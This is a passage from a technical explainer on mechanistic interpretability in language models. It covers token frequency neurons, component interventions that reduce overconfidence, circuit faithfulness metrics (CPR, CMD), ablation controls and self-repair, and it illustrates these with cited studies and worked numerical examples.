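Adding a multiple of the frequency direction to the logits promotes common tokens and suppresses rare ones, and subtracting it does the opposite. The researchers ablated the neurons in the last layer one at a time, then repeated each ablation while holding the logits' component along this direction at its original value. For some neurons, holding the component fixed removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect on the loss. The researchers call these token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

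When neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M is more active, the model's predictions move closer to the token frequencies and become less confident. Surprisingly, the neuron's output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The researchers infer that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur.

As an invented example, suppose that the tokens "the", "cat" and "okapi" have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Subtracting half of the frequency direction from the logits lowers the logit of "the", the most common token, and changes the probabilities to about 0.71, 0.19 and 0.11, which are closer to the frequencies.

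Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons act on the logits directly, so they can change how the tokens rank. The ablations are causal evidence that they shift predictions along the frequency direction, but it is a further inference that they serve to regulate confidence. Neuron 417's activity measurably raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right.

### Switching off heads that support confident errors

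Researchers can also look for the components behind overconfidence and turn them down. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions. They define confidence as the probability the model gives to its chosen option, not anything the model states about itself.

They measure calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

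ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |share that are right − average confidence|)

An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average.

Their method sorts a few dozen answers into four groups by whether they are right and whether the confidence is at least 0.5. For each group, it multiplies every attention head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1 and searches for settings that preserve the model's answers. It runs this search twice, favouring low numbers and then high ones, and counts a head as supporting that group of answers if it stays on both times. The method then pools the heads that support confident errors with those that don't support confident right answers, ranks them, and switches off the top eight or ten on every question.

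On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.049 with this method and 0.057 with temperature scaling. Its accuracy was 61.2 per cent with this method and 60.1 per cent with temperature scaling, but the first figure had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the difference means little. Calibration improved more on medical entrance-exam questions. There, the three models tested (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) had ECEs of about 0.037 or 0.038 with this method, compared with 0.056 to 0.060 with temperature scaling.

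The heads that support confident errors seem to be largely heads the model needs to answer at all, so these results don't show that it has heads dedicated to overconfidence. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that support confident errors, LLaMA's accuracy on MMLU fell to 20.4 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and ECE rose to 0.47. Switching off random sets of the same number of heads did about as much damage.

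The successful version also raised confidence in some cases. On MMLU, it reduced ECE by about 0.10 among right answers with low confidence. Ideal confidence for right answers is 1, so a lower ECE here means the model became more confident. The improvement on confident errors, the main target, was smaller. The researchers tuned the method to keep any increase in ECE on confident right answers below 0.015.

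### Components that inflate stated confidence

A model that states its confidence as a number predicts that number as it does any other text. Flattening the output distribution wouldn't necessarily lower the number. If "90" is the most likely answer and all the logits shrink by the same factor, "90" remains the most likely. Evidence that entropy neurons flatten the distribution therefore doesn't show that they lower stated confidence.

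Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that determine the confidence scores Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct give for their own answers. The models first answered a factual question and then gave a score from 0 to 99. The questions came from PopQA and NQOpen, which ask for short free-form answers, and from MMLU.

No single token stands for high confidence, so the researchers used a logit difference between two sets of numbers:

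confidence signal = average logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

The measured signal was the logit of each number's first token. On PopQA, changes in this signal correlated with changes in the stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

To get contrasting prompts, the researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one. They kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the confidence signal. They then scored each connection between components using integrated gradients at five points between the original and edited prompts, and added up the scores for each attention head and MLP layer.

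The highest-scoring components were mostly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen they were nearly all MLP layers, while in Llama two attention heads, L14H3 and L13H18, also ranked high. Keeping only the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, preserved most of the signal. Removing those connections eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of the signal on PopQA and NQOpen.

The components were similar across datasets. For each model, the top-ten lists for any two datasets shared at least eight components, hence the reported overlap of at least 80 per cent. Only seven of Llama's components appear on all three lists, and one of those, the first MLP layer, had no effect when the researchers replaced its output alone.

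#### Confidence in what the model said

The components respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is true. Zhao and colleagues showed this with Qwen on PopQA by replacing the model's wrong answer with other answers. The correct answer lowered the signal by 8.50, a plausible wrong answer by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase by 8.68. The top ten components were the same for the correct answer and the plausible wrong one.

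This makes it doubtful that intervening on these components can lower confidence only in wrong answers. The researchers tried two interventions on the top ten components, applying each to every question. One replaced the components' outputs with averages from the prompts with the correct answers, and the other subtracted an adjustable multiple of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table gives ECE before and after the best intervention for each dataset.

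| Dataset | Qwen2.5-3B, before → after | Llama-3.2-3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.570 → 0.018 |
| NQOpen | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

These improvements are large but somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best setting using results on the same questions. In a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA.

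ECE alone doesn't measure whether a model stayed confident where its confidence was warranted. A model that is right on 20 per cent of questions could reach an ECE of zero by stating 20 per cent every time, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), also penalises this failure, and lower is better. For Llama on PopQA, the intervention with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder one had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The last reductions in ECE therefore seem to have made the model's confidence somewhat less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

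In all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, a standard correction reached a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than their best intervention. The correction is fitted to labelled examples and adjusts the model's stated confidence afterwards. They present the interventions as further evidence for the circuit and don't claim that they outperform such corrections.

That evidence is causal, but it concerns components that raise stated confidence. Turning them down lowers the number, which doesn't show that other components work to lower it. The researchers also ran the same search on cases where inserting the correct answer raised confidence, and found a different set of components that included none of the original top ten. They excluded those cases from the rest of the study, so it remains open whether any component normally lowers the stated number. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't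 answer" features promote an apology, which is a different behaviour from stating a low number.

### Lowering stated confidence only when the answer is wrong

An intervention that reduces overconfidence without reducing warranted confidence needs some information about whether the answer is right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, take this information from the model's internal state. They gave mathematics problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B, and required them to finish with a "yes" or "no" field indicating whether they were confident. Qwen answered "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time.

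The researchers trained a probe on the residual stream in a middle layer, at the fixed text between the answer and the "yes" or "no". It estimates the probability that a confident answer is wrong. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the method rescales the attention heads in the next four layers:

new output of a head = (1 + (g − 1) × s) × original output

Here s is the probe's estimate, and g is a number learned for each head. If the estimate is below 0.5, s is zero and the head is unchanged. g was trained to push the model towards "no" on wrong answers while preserving at least 70 per cent of its preference for "yes" on right ones. The rest of the model and the answer it has already given stay the same.

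| Model | Where the method acts | ECE | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nowhere | 0.219 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token before "yes" or "no" | 0.117 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | The five tokens before that | 0.092 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | Nowhere | 0.263 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B | Last token before "yes" or "no" | 0.169 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
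| Gemma3-4B | The five tokens before that | 0.236 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

If most answers are right, the method can affect many right answers even when it affects only a small percentage of them. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 confident answers are right and 250 are wrong. At Qwen's rates for the last token, the method would withdraw confidence from about 206 wrong answers and 81 right ones. Acting on the five earlier tokens would change these numbers to about 158 and 38.

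The method lowers confidence overall, but it also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When it acted on the last token, the chance that Qwen gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 66.5 to 90.3 per cent. Adding a fixed direction to the model's internal state, without learned settings for the heads, changed almost nothing.

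Gemma's weaker results probably reflect a weaker signal, since the probe separated right answers from wrong ones less well in that model. The researchers tested only mathematics problems with a yes-or-no field, so the results may not extend to confidence expressed in ordinary prose.

The experiment is causal evidence that changing these heads can selectively lower stated confidence, but it doesn't show that any of them normally does so. The learned number g can strengthen a head as well as weaken it, and the researchers fitted it to produce the outcome they wanted. Li and colleagues say that the numbers don't explain how individual heads represent or combine information about correctness. The probe's success does show that Qwen's internal state carries considerable information about which of its answers are wrong, even though the unmodified model reports confidence in nearly all of them.

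## What does a circuit lose when its suppressing parts are left out?

Leaving out suppressing components can make a circuit better at a task than the model it came from. To score a circuit, researchers keep its components, ablate the rest of the model, and compare performance on the task with the full model's. Suppose the score is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and the promoters contribute +5 in total while a suppressor contributes −2. The full model scores +3, but the promoters alone score +5, or 167 per cent of the full model's score. A circuit with only the promoters overstates the model's logit difference and can't explain why the full model's is smaller.

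Researchers call this ratio faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as:

faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance with everything ablated) / (full model's performance − performance with everything ablated)

A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and a score of 1 means it matches the model. Scores can fall outside this range. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 1.25, and one of −0.47 for a circuit tested on a different task from the one used to find it.

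A perfect score doesn't show that a circuit includes the suppressors. If the promoters' +5 comes from one component that adds 3 and another that adds 2, the first component alone scores 100 per cent, even though this circuit omits the other promoter and the suppressor. Errors can also cancel across prompts. If the full model scores +3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores +5 and +1, the totals match, but the circuit is off by 67 per cent on each prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares using totals with averaging the errors on each prompt. It favours totals, partly because the percentage error on a single prompt can be very large when the full model's score is close to zero.

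In this kind of scoring, a head's sign gives the direction of its effect on the task measure. When "Mary" is correct, a head that lowers "John" counts as positive, while L10H7, which lowers "Mary", counts as negative. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "negative components" for parts that suppress wrong answers, and a circuit needs these parts to perform well.

### Faithful but incomplete

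Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for indirect object identification by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. They left the MLP layers intact. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative name movers or the backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are ablated. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so by this measure it was more faithful than the circuit with the suppressing heads. The effects of the two omissions may partly cancel, as in the invented example, but the experiment didn't remove the negative heads on their own.

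Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness. It removes the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checks that their performance stays similar:

incompleteness = |performance of the circuit without the set − performance of the model without the set|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every set. There are too many sets to try them all, so the researchers picked some at random, removed whole classes of heads, and searched for the sets with the worst scores.

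The simpler circuit failed even the first two tests, while the full circuit passed them. But the search found sets on which the full circuit's incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. So even the full circuit, which includes the negative heads, is missing something important.

Completeness can reveal a missing suppressor only if that suppressor interacts with the components in the circuit. Suppose again that the circuit consists only of the component that adds 3. If all effects add up, removing that component leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 2 − 2 = 0, so the test detects no difference. But if the suppressor acts only when that component is present, removing the component leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at +2, so the test detects a difference. L10H7 is closer to the second case, because its attention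 to "Mary" depends on the name movers.

### Why an automated search drops negative heads

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated part of the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the value passing along each edge with the value from an altered prompt, and permanently removes the edge if this worsens a chosen measure by less than a threshold.

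ACDC removes an edge if doing so lowers the chosen measure by less than a threshold. If that measure is the logit difference, removing a suppressor's edge raises it, so ACDC removes the edge whatever the threshold. With this measure, ACDC never found the negative name movers on the indirect object task. Some of the small circuits found by optimising the logit difference reached values above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts.

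Conmy and colleagues therefore preferred the KL divergence from the full model's output. With this measure, removing a suppressor counts as damage even if it makes the right answer more likely. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all in the published circuit, but none was a negative name mover. At about 0.004, it found both negative name movers, along with many heads that weren't in the published circuit. This larger circuit had 443 of the model's 32,923 edges.

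The choice of measure also affected how well ACDC recovered the published circuit as a whole. The area under the ROC curve was 0.869 with the KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference, where 1 means ACDC separated the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest and 0.5 is chance. We can't attribute the whole gap to negative heads, and the published circuit used as the reference may contain mistakes.

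Two other rules seem better suited to keeping suppressors, but both worked poorly:

- **Match the model's logit difference.** This rule was unstable, because once a partial circuit scores above the model, removing a promoter brings it closer to the target. In the invented example, a circuit that has lost the suppressor scores +5, so dropping the promoter that adds 2 looks like an improvement.
- **Keep every edge whose removal changes the logit difference much in either direction.** On the indirect object task, this recovered the published circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference did.

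### Two scores for two aims

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims. One is to find the components that make the model succeed at a task, and the other is to find every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. Leaving out suppressors can improve a circuit's score under the first aim but lowers it under the second, because the circuit no longer reproduces what the model does.

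The benchmark has a separate score for each aim. Both use a series of circuits of increasing size, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. Higher is better, and there is no penalty for exceeding 1.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and scoring 1.5 is as bad as scoring 0.5.

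How researchers select the components matters as much as how they score the circuit. Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to the connections (edges) between components instead of the components, and gives each edge a signed estimate of its effect. A positive score means the edge helps performance. Researchers can then add edges starting from the highest signed score, which leaves the most harmful until last, or from the highest absolute score, which adds strong edges of either sign early.

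Suppose a model has three components with effects of +4, +1 and −2. In this small example, we can use an average over the three circuit sizes instead of the area.

| Order of selection | Faithfulness with 1, 2 and 3 components | Average faithfulness (CPR) | Average distance from 1 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: +4, +1, −2 | 1.33, 1.67, 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Absolute: +4, −2, +1 | 1.33, 0.67, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

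Mueller and colleagues use signed scores to build the circuits for CPR and absolute scores to build those for CMD, because each gives better results on that metric.

As a result, a method's two scores usually come from different circuits. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits could achieve both, because if faithfulness averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.20. The method can find a circuit that far outperforms the model, as measured by CPR, and a different one that closely resembles it, as measured by CMD.

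### Too many suppressors

Absolute selection doesn't always give the better CMD. If the effects are −5, +4 and +4, absolute selection adds the suppressor first, and the smallest circuit has a faithfulness of −1.67. The average distance from 1 is then 1.33, compared with 0.67 for signed selection. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components can get a worse score for including them. That is a good reason not to use CMD to test whether a method finds suppressors. But a measure of how closely a circuit resembles the model should penalise a circuit that contains a suppressor but lacks the promoters that normally outweigh it.

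Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, observed the same problem in real circuits. To address it, they reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then filled the rest with the remaining edges that had the highest absolute scores. On the data they used for tuning, this reduced CMD for GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task from 0.041 to 0.022. But it helped in only three of the six combinations of model and task, and the best share varied between combinations.

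They also found that some edges don't have a stable sign. When they recalculated the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1 per cent of edges in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task were positive in some samples and negative in others. The figure was 6.5 per cent for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. An unstable sign may reflect a noisy estimate, or an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

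Filtering out edges with inconsistent signs improved CPR in all six combinations but worsened CMD in four. For Qwen on the indirect object task, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. These edges can therefore matter for reproducing the model's behaviour, even if no one can label them as promoting or suppressing.

### Do the rankings change?

Methods rank mostly the same on the two scores. Mueller and colleagues found that the version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients that varies the model's inputs did best on average on both. A method that learns which edges to keep so as to preserve the model's output was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, which makes sense because it doesn't select only for helpful edges.

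The rankings differ sharply for multiple-choice questions in two models:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B: CPR | Gemma-2 2B: CMD | Llama-3.1 8B: CPR | Llama-3.1 8B: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects neurons, with integrated gradients | 1.71 | 0.29 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Selects edges, with integrated gradients | 1.64 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Selects edges, plain attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

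The method that selects neurons has the highest CPR in both models, but its CMD is several times that of the best method. Negative components may explain only part of this high CMD, because including a neuron counts as including a share of all its outgoing edges, which makes it harder to build a small circuit that resembles the model.

Different teams also led on the two scores in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report especially strong CMD results for Nikankin and colleagues' submission, while the strongest CPR results came from a method that averages the edge scores of four other methods. The gaps in CMD were often only about 0.01, so the CMD ranking means little in some columns.

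Signed selection and CPR are the natural choice for finding the components that help a model succeed. Absolute selection and CMD are suited to explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. A study of suppression also needs absolute selection, but it should report each component's sign as well, because a ranking by absolute score discards the sign, as the influence score for attribution graphs does.

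### Methods from 2026

Several recent papers select components by absolute score. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, adds attention heads and MLP components in order of that score and looks for a circuit with 85 per cent faithfulness. In the three-component example, the first component alone has a faithfulness of 133 per cent, so a search that stops at the first circuit above 85 per cent would leave out the suppressor.

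*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) improves attribution patching's estimates by accounting for how the gradient changes, then ranks heads by the size of their estimated effects. For the indirect object task in GPT-2, this method recovered all 20 heads in a reference set based on activation patching, while plain attribution patching recovered 95 per cent of them. This suggests that the method finds the heads with large effects, but the comparison doesn't test whether it gets the signs of those effects right.

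*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates its method on the benchmark using CMD, which measures how closely a circuit resembles the full model. For Llama 3.1 models, the method ranked first on three tasks and second on the other two. These results don't show how it would rank on CPR.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which looks for circuits while accounting for interactions between components, includes signed scores for individual heads among its comparisons. It also splits CPR into the area below 1 and the area above 1. The area above 1 measures how much of the score comes from the circuit outperforming the model, so missing suppressors would increase it. In the three-component example, signed selection's CPR of 1.33 splits into 1.00 below and 0.33 above, while absolute selection's CPR of 1.00 splits into 0.89 below and 0.11 above.

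Even with the split, a score can't identify the right circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases in which a worse circuit scored better on faithfulness than a better circuit of the same size, produced by the same method.

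## How can the label "suppressing" be tested by intervention?

If a node suppresses "love", turning the node down should raise the logit of "love", and turning the node up should lower that logit. Both effects should be larger than those of changing similar nodes picked at random, and they should also appear on prompts that weren't used to find the node.

Turning the node down is usually a stronger test than turning it up. A token becomes a leading candidate because many components contribute to it, so damage almost anywhere in the model tends to lower its logit, while few kinds of damage raise it. If the logit for "love" falls when a researcher turns a node up, the node may suppress "love", or the intervention may have disrupted the model. If the logit rises when the researcher turns the node down, disruption is a less likely explanation.

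### How easily an answer disappears

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) shows how often random interventions remove an answer. The paper revises the 2025 work on grouping features into concept nodes. It labels features by how they respond to a few extra prompts about the same concepts, then tests the labels by swapping one fact for another in Gemma-2-2B. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, the researchers turn down features for Indiana and Indianapolis, turn up features for Minnesota and Saint Paul, and check whether the answer changes from Indianapolis to Saint Paul.

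Each swap also had three controls, which used randomly chosen features from outside the relevant concept nodes. Each control had the same number of features in each layer as the real intervention. The table gives the results at the default settings.

| Question | Original answer disappeared: labelled features | Original answer disappeared: random features | New answer appeared: labelled features | New answer appeared: random features |
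|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Author of a book | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| First name of a painter | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four domains, the random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. Checking only whether the original answer disappeared would therefore have "confirmed" labels that had nothing to do with the question. Whether the new answer appears distinguishes the labelled features from the random ones much better. (The 4.6 per cent for state capitals conflicts with another table in the paper, which gives 0.2 per cent, but both are far below 31.4 per cent.) Even the labelled features removed the original answer without producing the new one in 36 to 66 per cent of swaps, depending on the domain.

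These were strong interventions. The researchers added −2 times the original contribution of each feature they turned down, which reverses the contribution, and 20 times that of each feature they turned up. Weaker interventions would probably remove fewer answers, so the percentages don't apply to other experiments.

The default strength of 20 was also a poor choice, since most successful swaps after a search used strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. When Birardi and Paulo picked the best strength and the best combination of concept nodes for each swap, the labelled features produced the new answer in 72.8 per cent of swaps for capitals, 77.8 for authors, 41.7 for founders and 18.9 for painters. They also searched over strengths for the random features, which raised those features' success rate for founders to 7.6 per cent. Without that search, some of the labelled features' advantage would have come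 from tuning rather than from their labels. The comparison still slightly favours the labelled features, because the search covered seven combinations of them and only three sets of random features.

Another control used features that were chosen only for their high influence scores and had about the same total influence as the labelled features. These features produced the new answer in at most 7.1 per cent of swaps. The difference from the labelled features was clear for capitals, authors and founders but not for painters, where the comparison covered only 56 swaps.

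A test of suppression can use the same kinds of control, but the random nodes must also be active on the prompt. Turning down an inactive node changes nothing, so any effect would look impressive compared with a control made of inactive nodes.

### When a rise is easy too

The turn-down test is weaker if the target is already unlikely, and a successful suppressor often makes its target unlikely. In the toy vocabulary with logits of 2, 1 and 0, token C has a probability of 0.09. If turning down a node damages the model and halves all the logits, C's probability rises to 0.19 and its logit goes from 1 below the average to 0.5 below, even if the node doesn't suppress C. To check for this, a researcher can test whether other unlikely tokens rose as much as the target and whether turning down random nodes has the same effect.

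Turning down a node can also make a token more likely by changing an earlier step in the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and set the features for a final digit of 6 to the opposite of their original values. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. These features would count as suppressing "98" if turning them down were the only test. The attribution graph gives a more useful description, in which they pass on the digit 6 while other features still supply the rough size of the sum. Labeling a feature as suppressing a token therefore requires a proposed route for the effect, such as a negative edge to the token or to a feature that promotes it, as well as evidence that the token becomes more likely when the feature is turned down.

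### What replaces the activation?

The sign of an ablation's effect can depend on the value that replaces the feature's activation, and even using the average activation, a common choice, can reverse it. Suppose a feature lowers the logit of "love" by 0.5 per unit of activation and has no other effect. Its activation on the current prompt is 2, so it contributes −1 to the logit, and its average activation over prompts of the same kind is 6. Replacing the activation with zero raises the logit by 1, but replacing it with the average lowers the logit by 2.

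| Replacement | New activation | New contribution | Change in the logit of "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Average | 6 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Value from another prompt | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Opposite of the original | −2 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

The feature's activation is above zero but below its average. Replacing it with zero strengthens the model's prediction of "love", while replacing it with the average increases the activation and weakens that prediction.

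This reversal is unlikely if the average covers all kinds of text and the feature is rarely active. A feature that averages 6 when active but is active on only one token in a thousand has an overall average of 0.006, which is almost zero. A reversal is more likely for attention heads and ordinary neurons, which contribute something on nearly every token, and for averages over a narrow set of similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also cite Miller and others, who found that scores for whole circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

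Negative activations raise another problem, because features in an attribution graph never have them in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's output. In the acronym example, setting the feature for an A in the right place to −1 times its original value had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG", while setting it to −5 times had a visible effect. They suspect that interventions on features capture only part of the underlying mechanism, so a larger change is needed to make up for the rest. They may be right, but a larger change is also more likely to disrupt the model generally.

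Testing several activation values is more informative than testing one. If a feature suppresses "love", the logit of "love" should rise steadily as the researcher reduces the feature's activation from its original value to zero. An effect that appears only when the activation is set to −5 is much weaker evidence about what the feature does on the prompt.

### Self-repair

The main confound is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an intervention. The first known example comes from the indirect object task. Patching the name movers' direct routes had sharply reduced the logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers and let the rest of the model respond, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Backup heads, four of which attend and copy much as the name movers do, compensated for part of the loss.

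The negative heads made up another part. Both had a less negative effect on the logit difference after the knockout, and L10H7's effect became positive. This could happen without L10H7 promoting "Mary". If the head attends less to "Mary" and more to "John", it will suppress "John" instead, which also raises the difference. Wang and colleagues' appendix doesn't report the two logits separately, so this explanation is only a possibility.

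Self-repair occurs in more than one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when a model is recalling facts, ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happens even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The effect is fairly local, since ablating a layer affects only a few later ones.

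McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's most likely token. If those layers lower it less when an earlier component stops promoting it, the score will fall by less than that component contributed.

#### Nothing left to suppress

Copy suppression causes self-repair in this way. If a researcher ablates the head that copies "love", a copy-suppressing head has nothing to suppress. Suppose the copying head adds 2 to the logit of "love" and the suppressing head subtracts 1.4 in response. Ablating the copying head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.6, which understates the copying head's direct contribution by 70 per cent.

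*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses the same proportions to explain what it calls anti-erasure. In erasure, a later component responds to an earlier one's output by partly cancelling it. Anti-erasure is the loss of this cancellation when the earlier output disappears. If the later component instead subtracted 1.4 regardless of the copying head, it would still do so after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full 2. The paper found anti-erasure in sparse sets of MLP neurons, so attention heads aren't the only components that repair a model this way.

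Ablating the suppressing head avoids this problem, because the copying head comes earlier and can't respond. The logit rises by the full 1.4 unless a later component compensates. In GPT-2 Small, L11H10 compensates for ablating L10H7. When L10H7 no longer lowers a copied token's logit, the token is still a strong candidate when L11H10 runs, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this by removing L10H7's effect on later components while leaving its direct effect on the output in place. The average loss rose about twice as much when they cut the connection to L11H10 as when they kept it. Without the connection, L11H10's input no longer reflects L10H7's suppression, so L11H10 suppresses the token again. They were surprised that the KL divergence from the original predictions hardly differed between the two cases.

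A small rise after turning down L10H7 wouldn't show that the head suppresses little. A researcher can measure L10H7's own contribution by holding L11H10 at its original output, or measure the two heads' joint contribution by ablating both.

#### Where the 39 per cent comes from

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the self-repair on the indirect object task comes from the two negative heads. They ablated the name movers and recorded each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. A head's share of the repair is:

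share = (contribution after − contribution before) / sum of these changes over all later heads

The shares of L10H7 and L11H10 add up to 39 per cent. A head that works against the right answer can count as repairing the model if it still lowers the logit difference after the ablation, but by less. Suppose its contribution changes from −2.0 to −0.8 while a backup head's changes from 0.2 to 2.0. The changes are +1.2 and +1.8, so the negative head's share is 1.2 / 3.0, or 40 per cent.

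Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name when the name movers copy it and more when the name movers are gone. They also raise the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the negative heads' 39 per cent to copy suppression, because the name movers control those heads on this task. As on ordinary text, the predicted token's unembedding direction explains only part of the negative heads' response, and it seems to matter little for most backup heads.

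The figure describes one task in one small model, and it is slightly unclear which heads were ablated. The main text refers to all three name movers, while the chart's caption mentions only those in layer 9, which would leave out L10H0. The calculation also compares changes among heads, so it doesn't measure how much of the total repair comes from MLP layers or normalisation.

#### Repair by normalisation

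Normalisation can compensate for an ablation even if no remaining head or neuron changes what it does. Entropy neurons shrink the logits by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Removing a component's output usually decreases that norm, which enlarges the logits.

Removing a component changes the length of the residual stream, so the final normalization rescales the contributions of all the other components. Suppose the component's output is at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, which has a length of 5 with the component and 4 without it. If the other components contribute +8 to the logit difference between the target and a rival, removing the component multiplies their contribution by 5/4, raising it to +10. This increase of 2 makes a suppressor's effect look larger and offsets some or all of a promoter's effect.

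| Component's direct contribution | Logit difference in the intact model | After removal, scale held fixed | After removal, scale free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| −2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Ablating the promoter in the first row appears to have no effect, because normalisation fully compensates for its removal. The component in the second row contributes nothing to either logit, but it passes the turn-down test for a suppressor. Entropy neurons can pass this test for whichever token the model ranks first. In the last row, removing the suppressor raises the logit difference by 4, twice the size of its direct contribution. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation scale held fixed distinguishes these cases.

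*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* replaced individual heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts and found that repair by normalisation matters in the later layers. This repair also depends on the choice of replacement, because zeros shorten the residual stream in the example, but an output of similar length from another prompt might leave the scale almost unchanged.

### Do attribution graphs predict the result?

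Researchers can use an attribution graph to choose which nodes to test, but a successful intervention sometimes only checks the graph's arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment with frozen attention is nearly guaranteed to confirm the direct edge between two features, because it uses the same fixed weights as the edge. Agreement is fully guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input.

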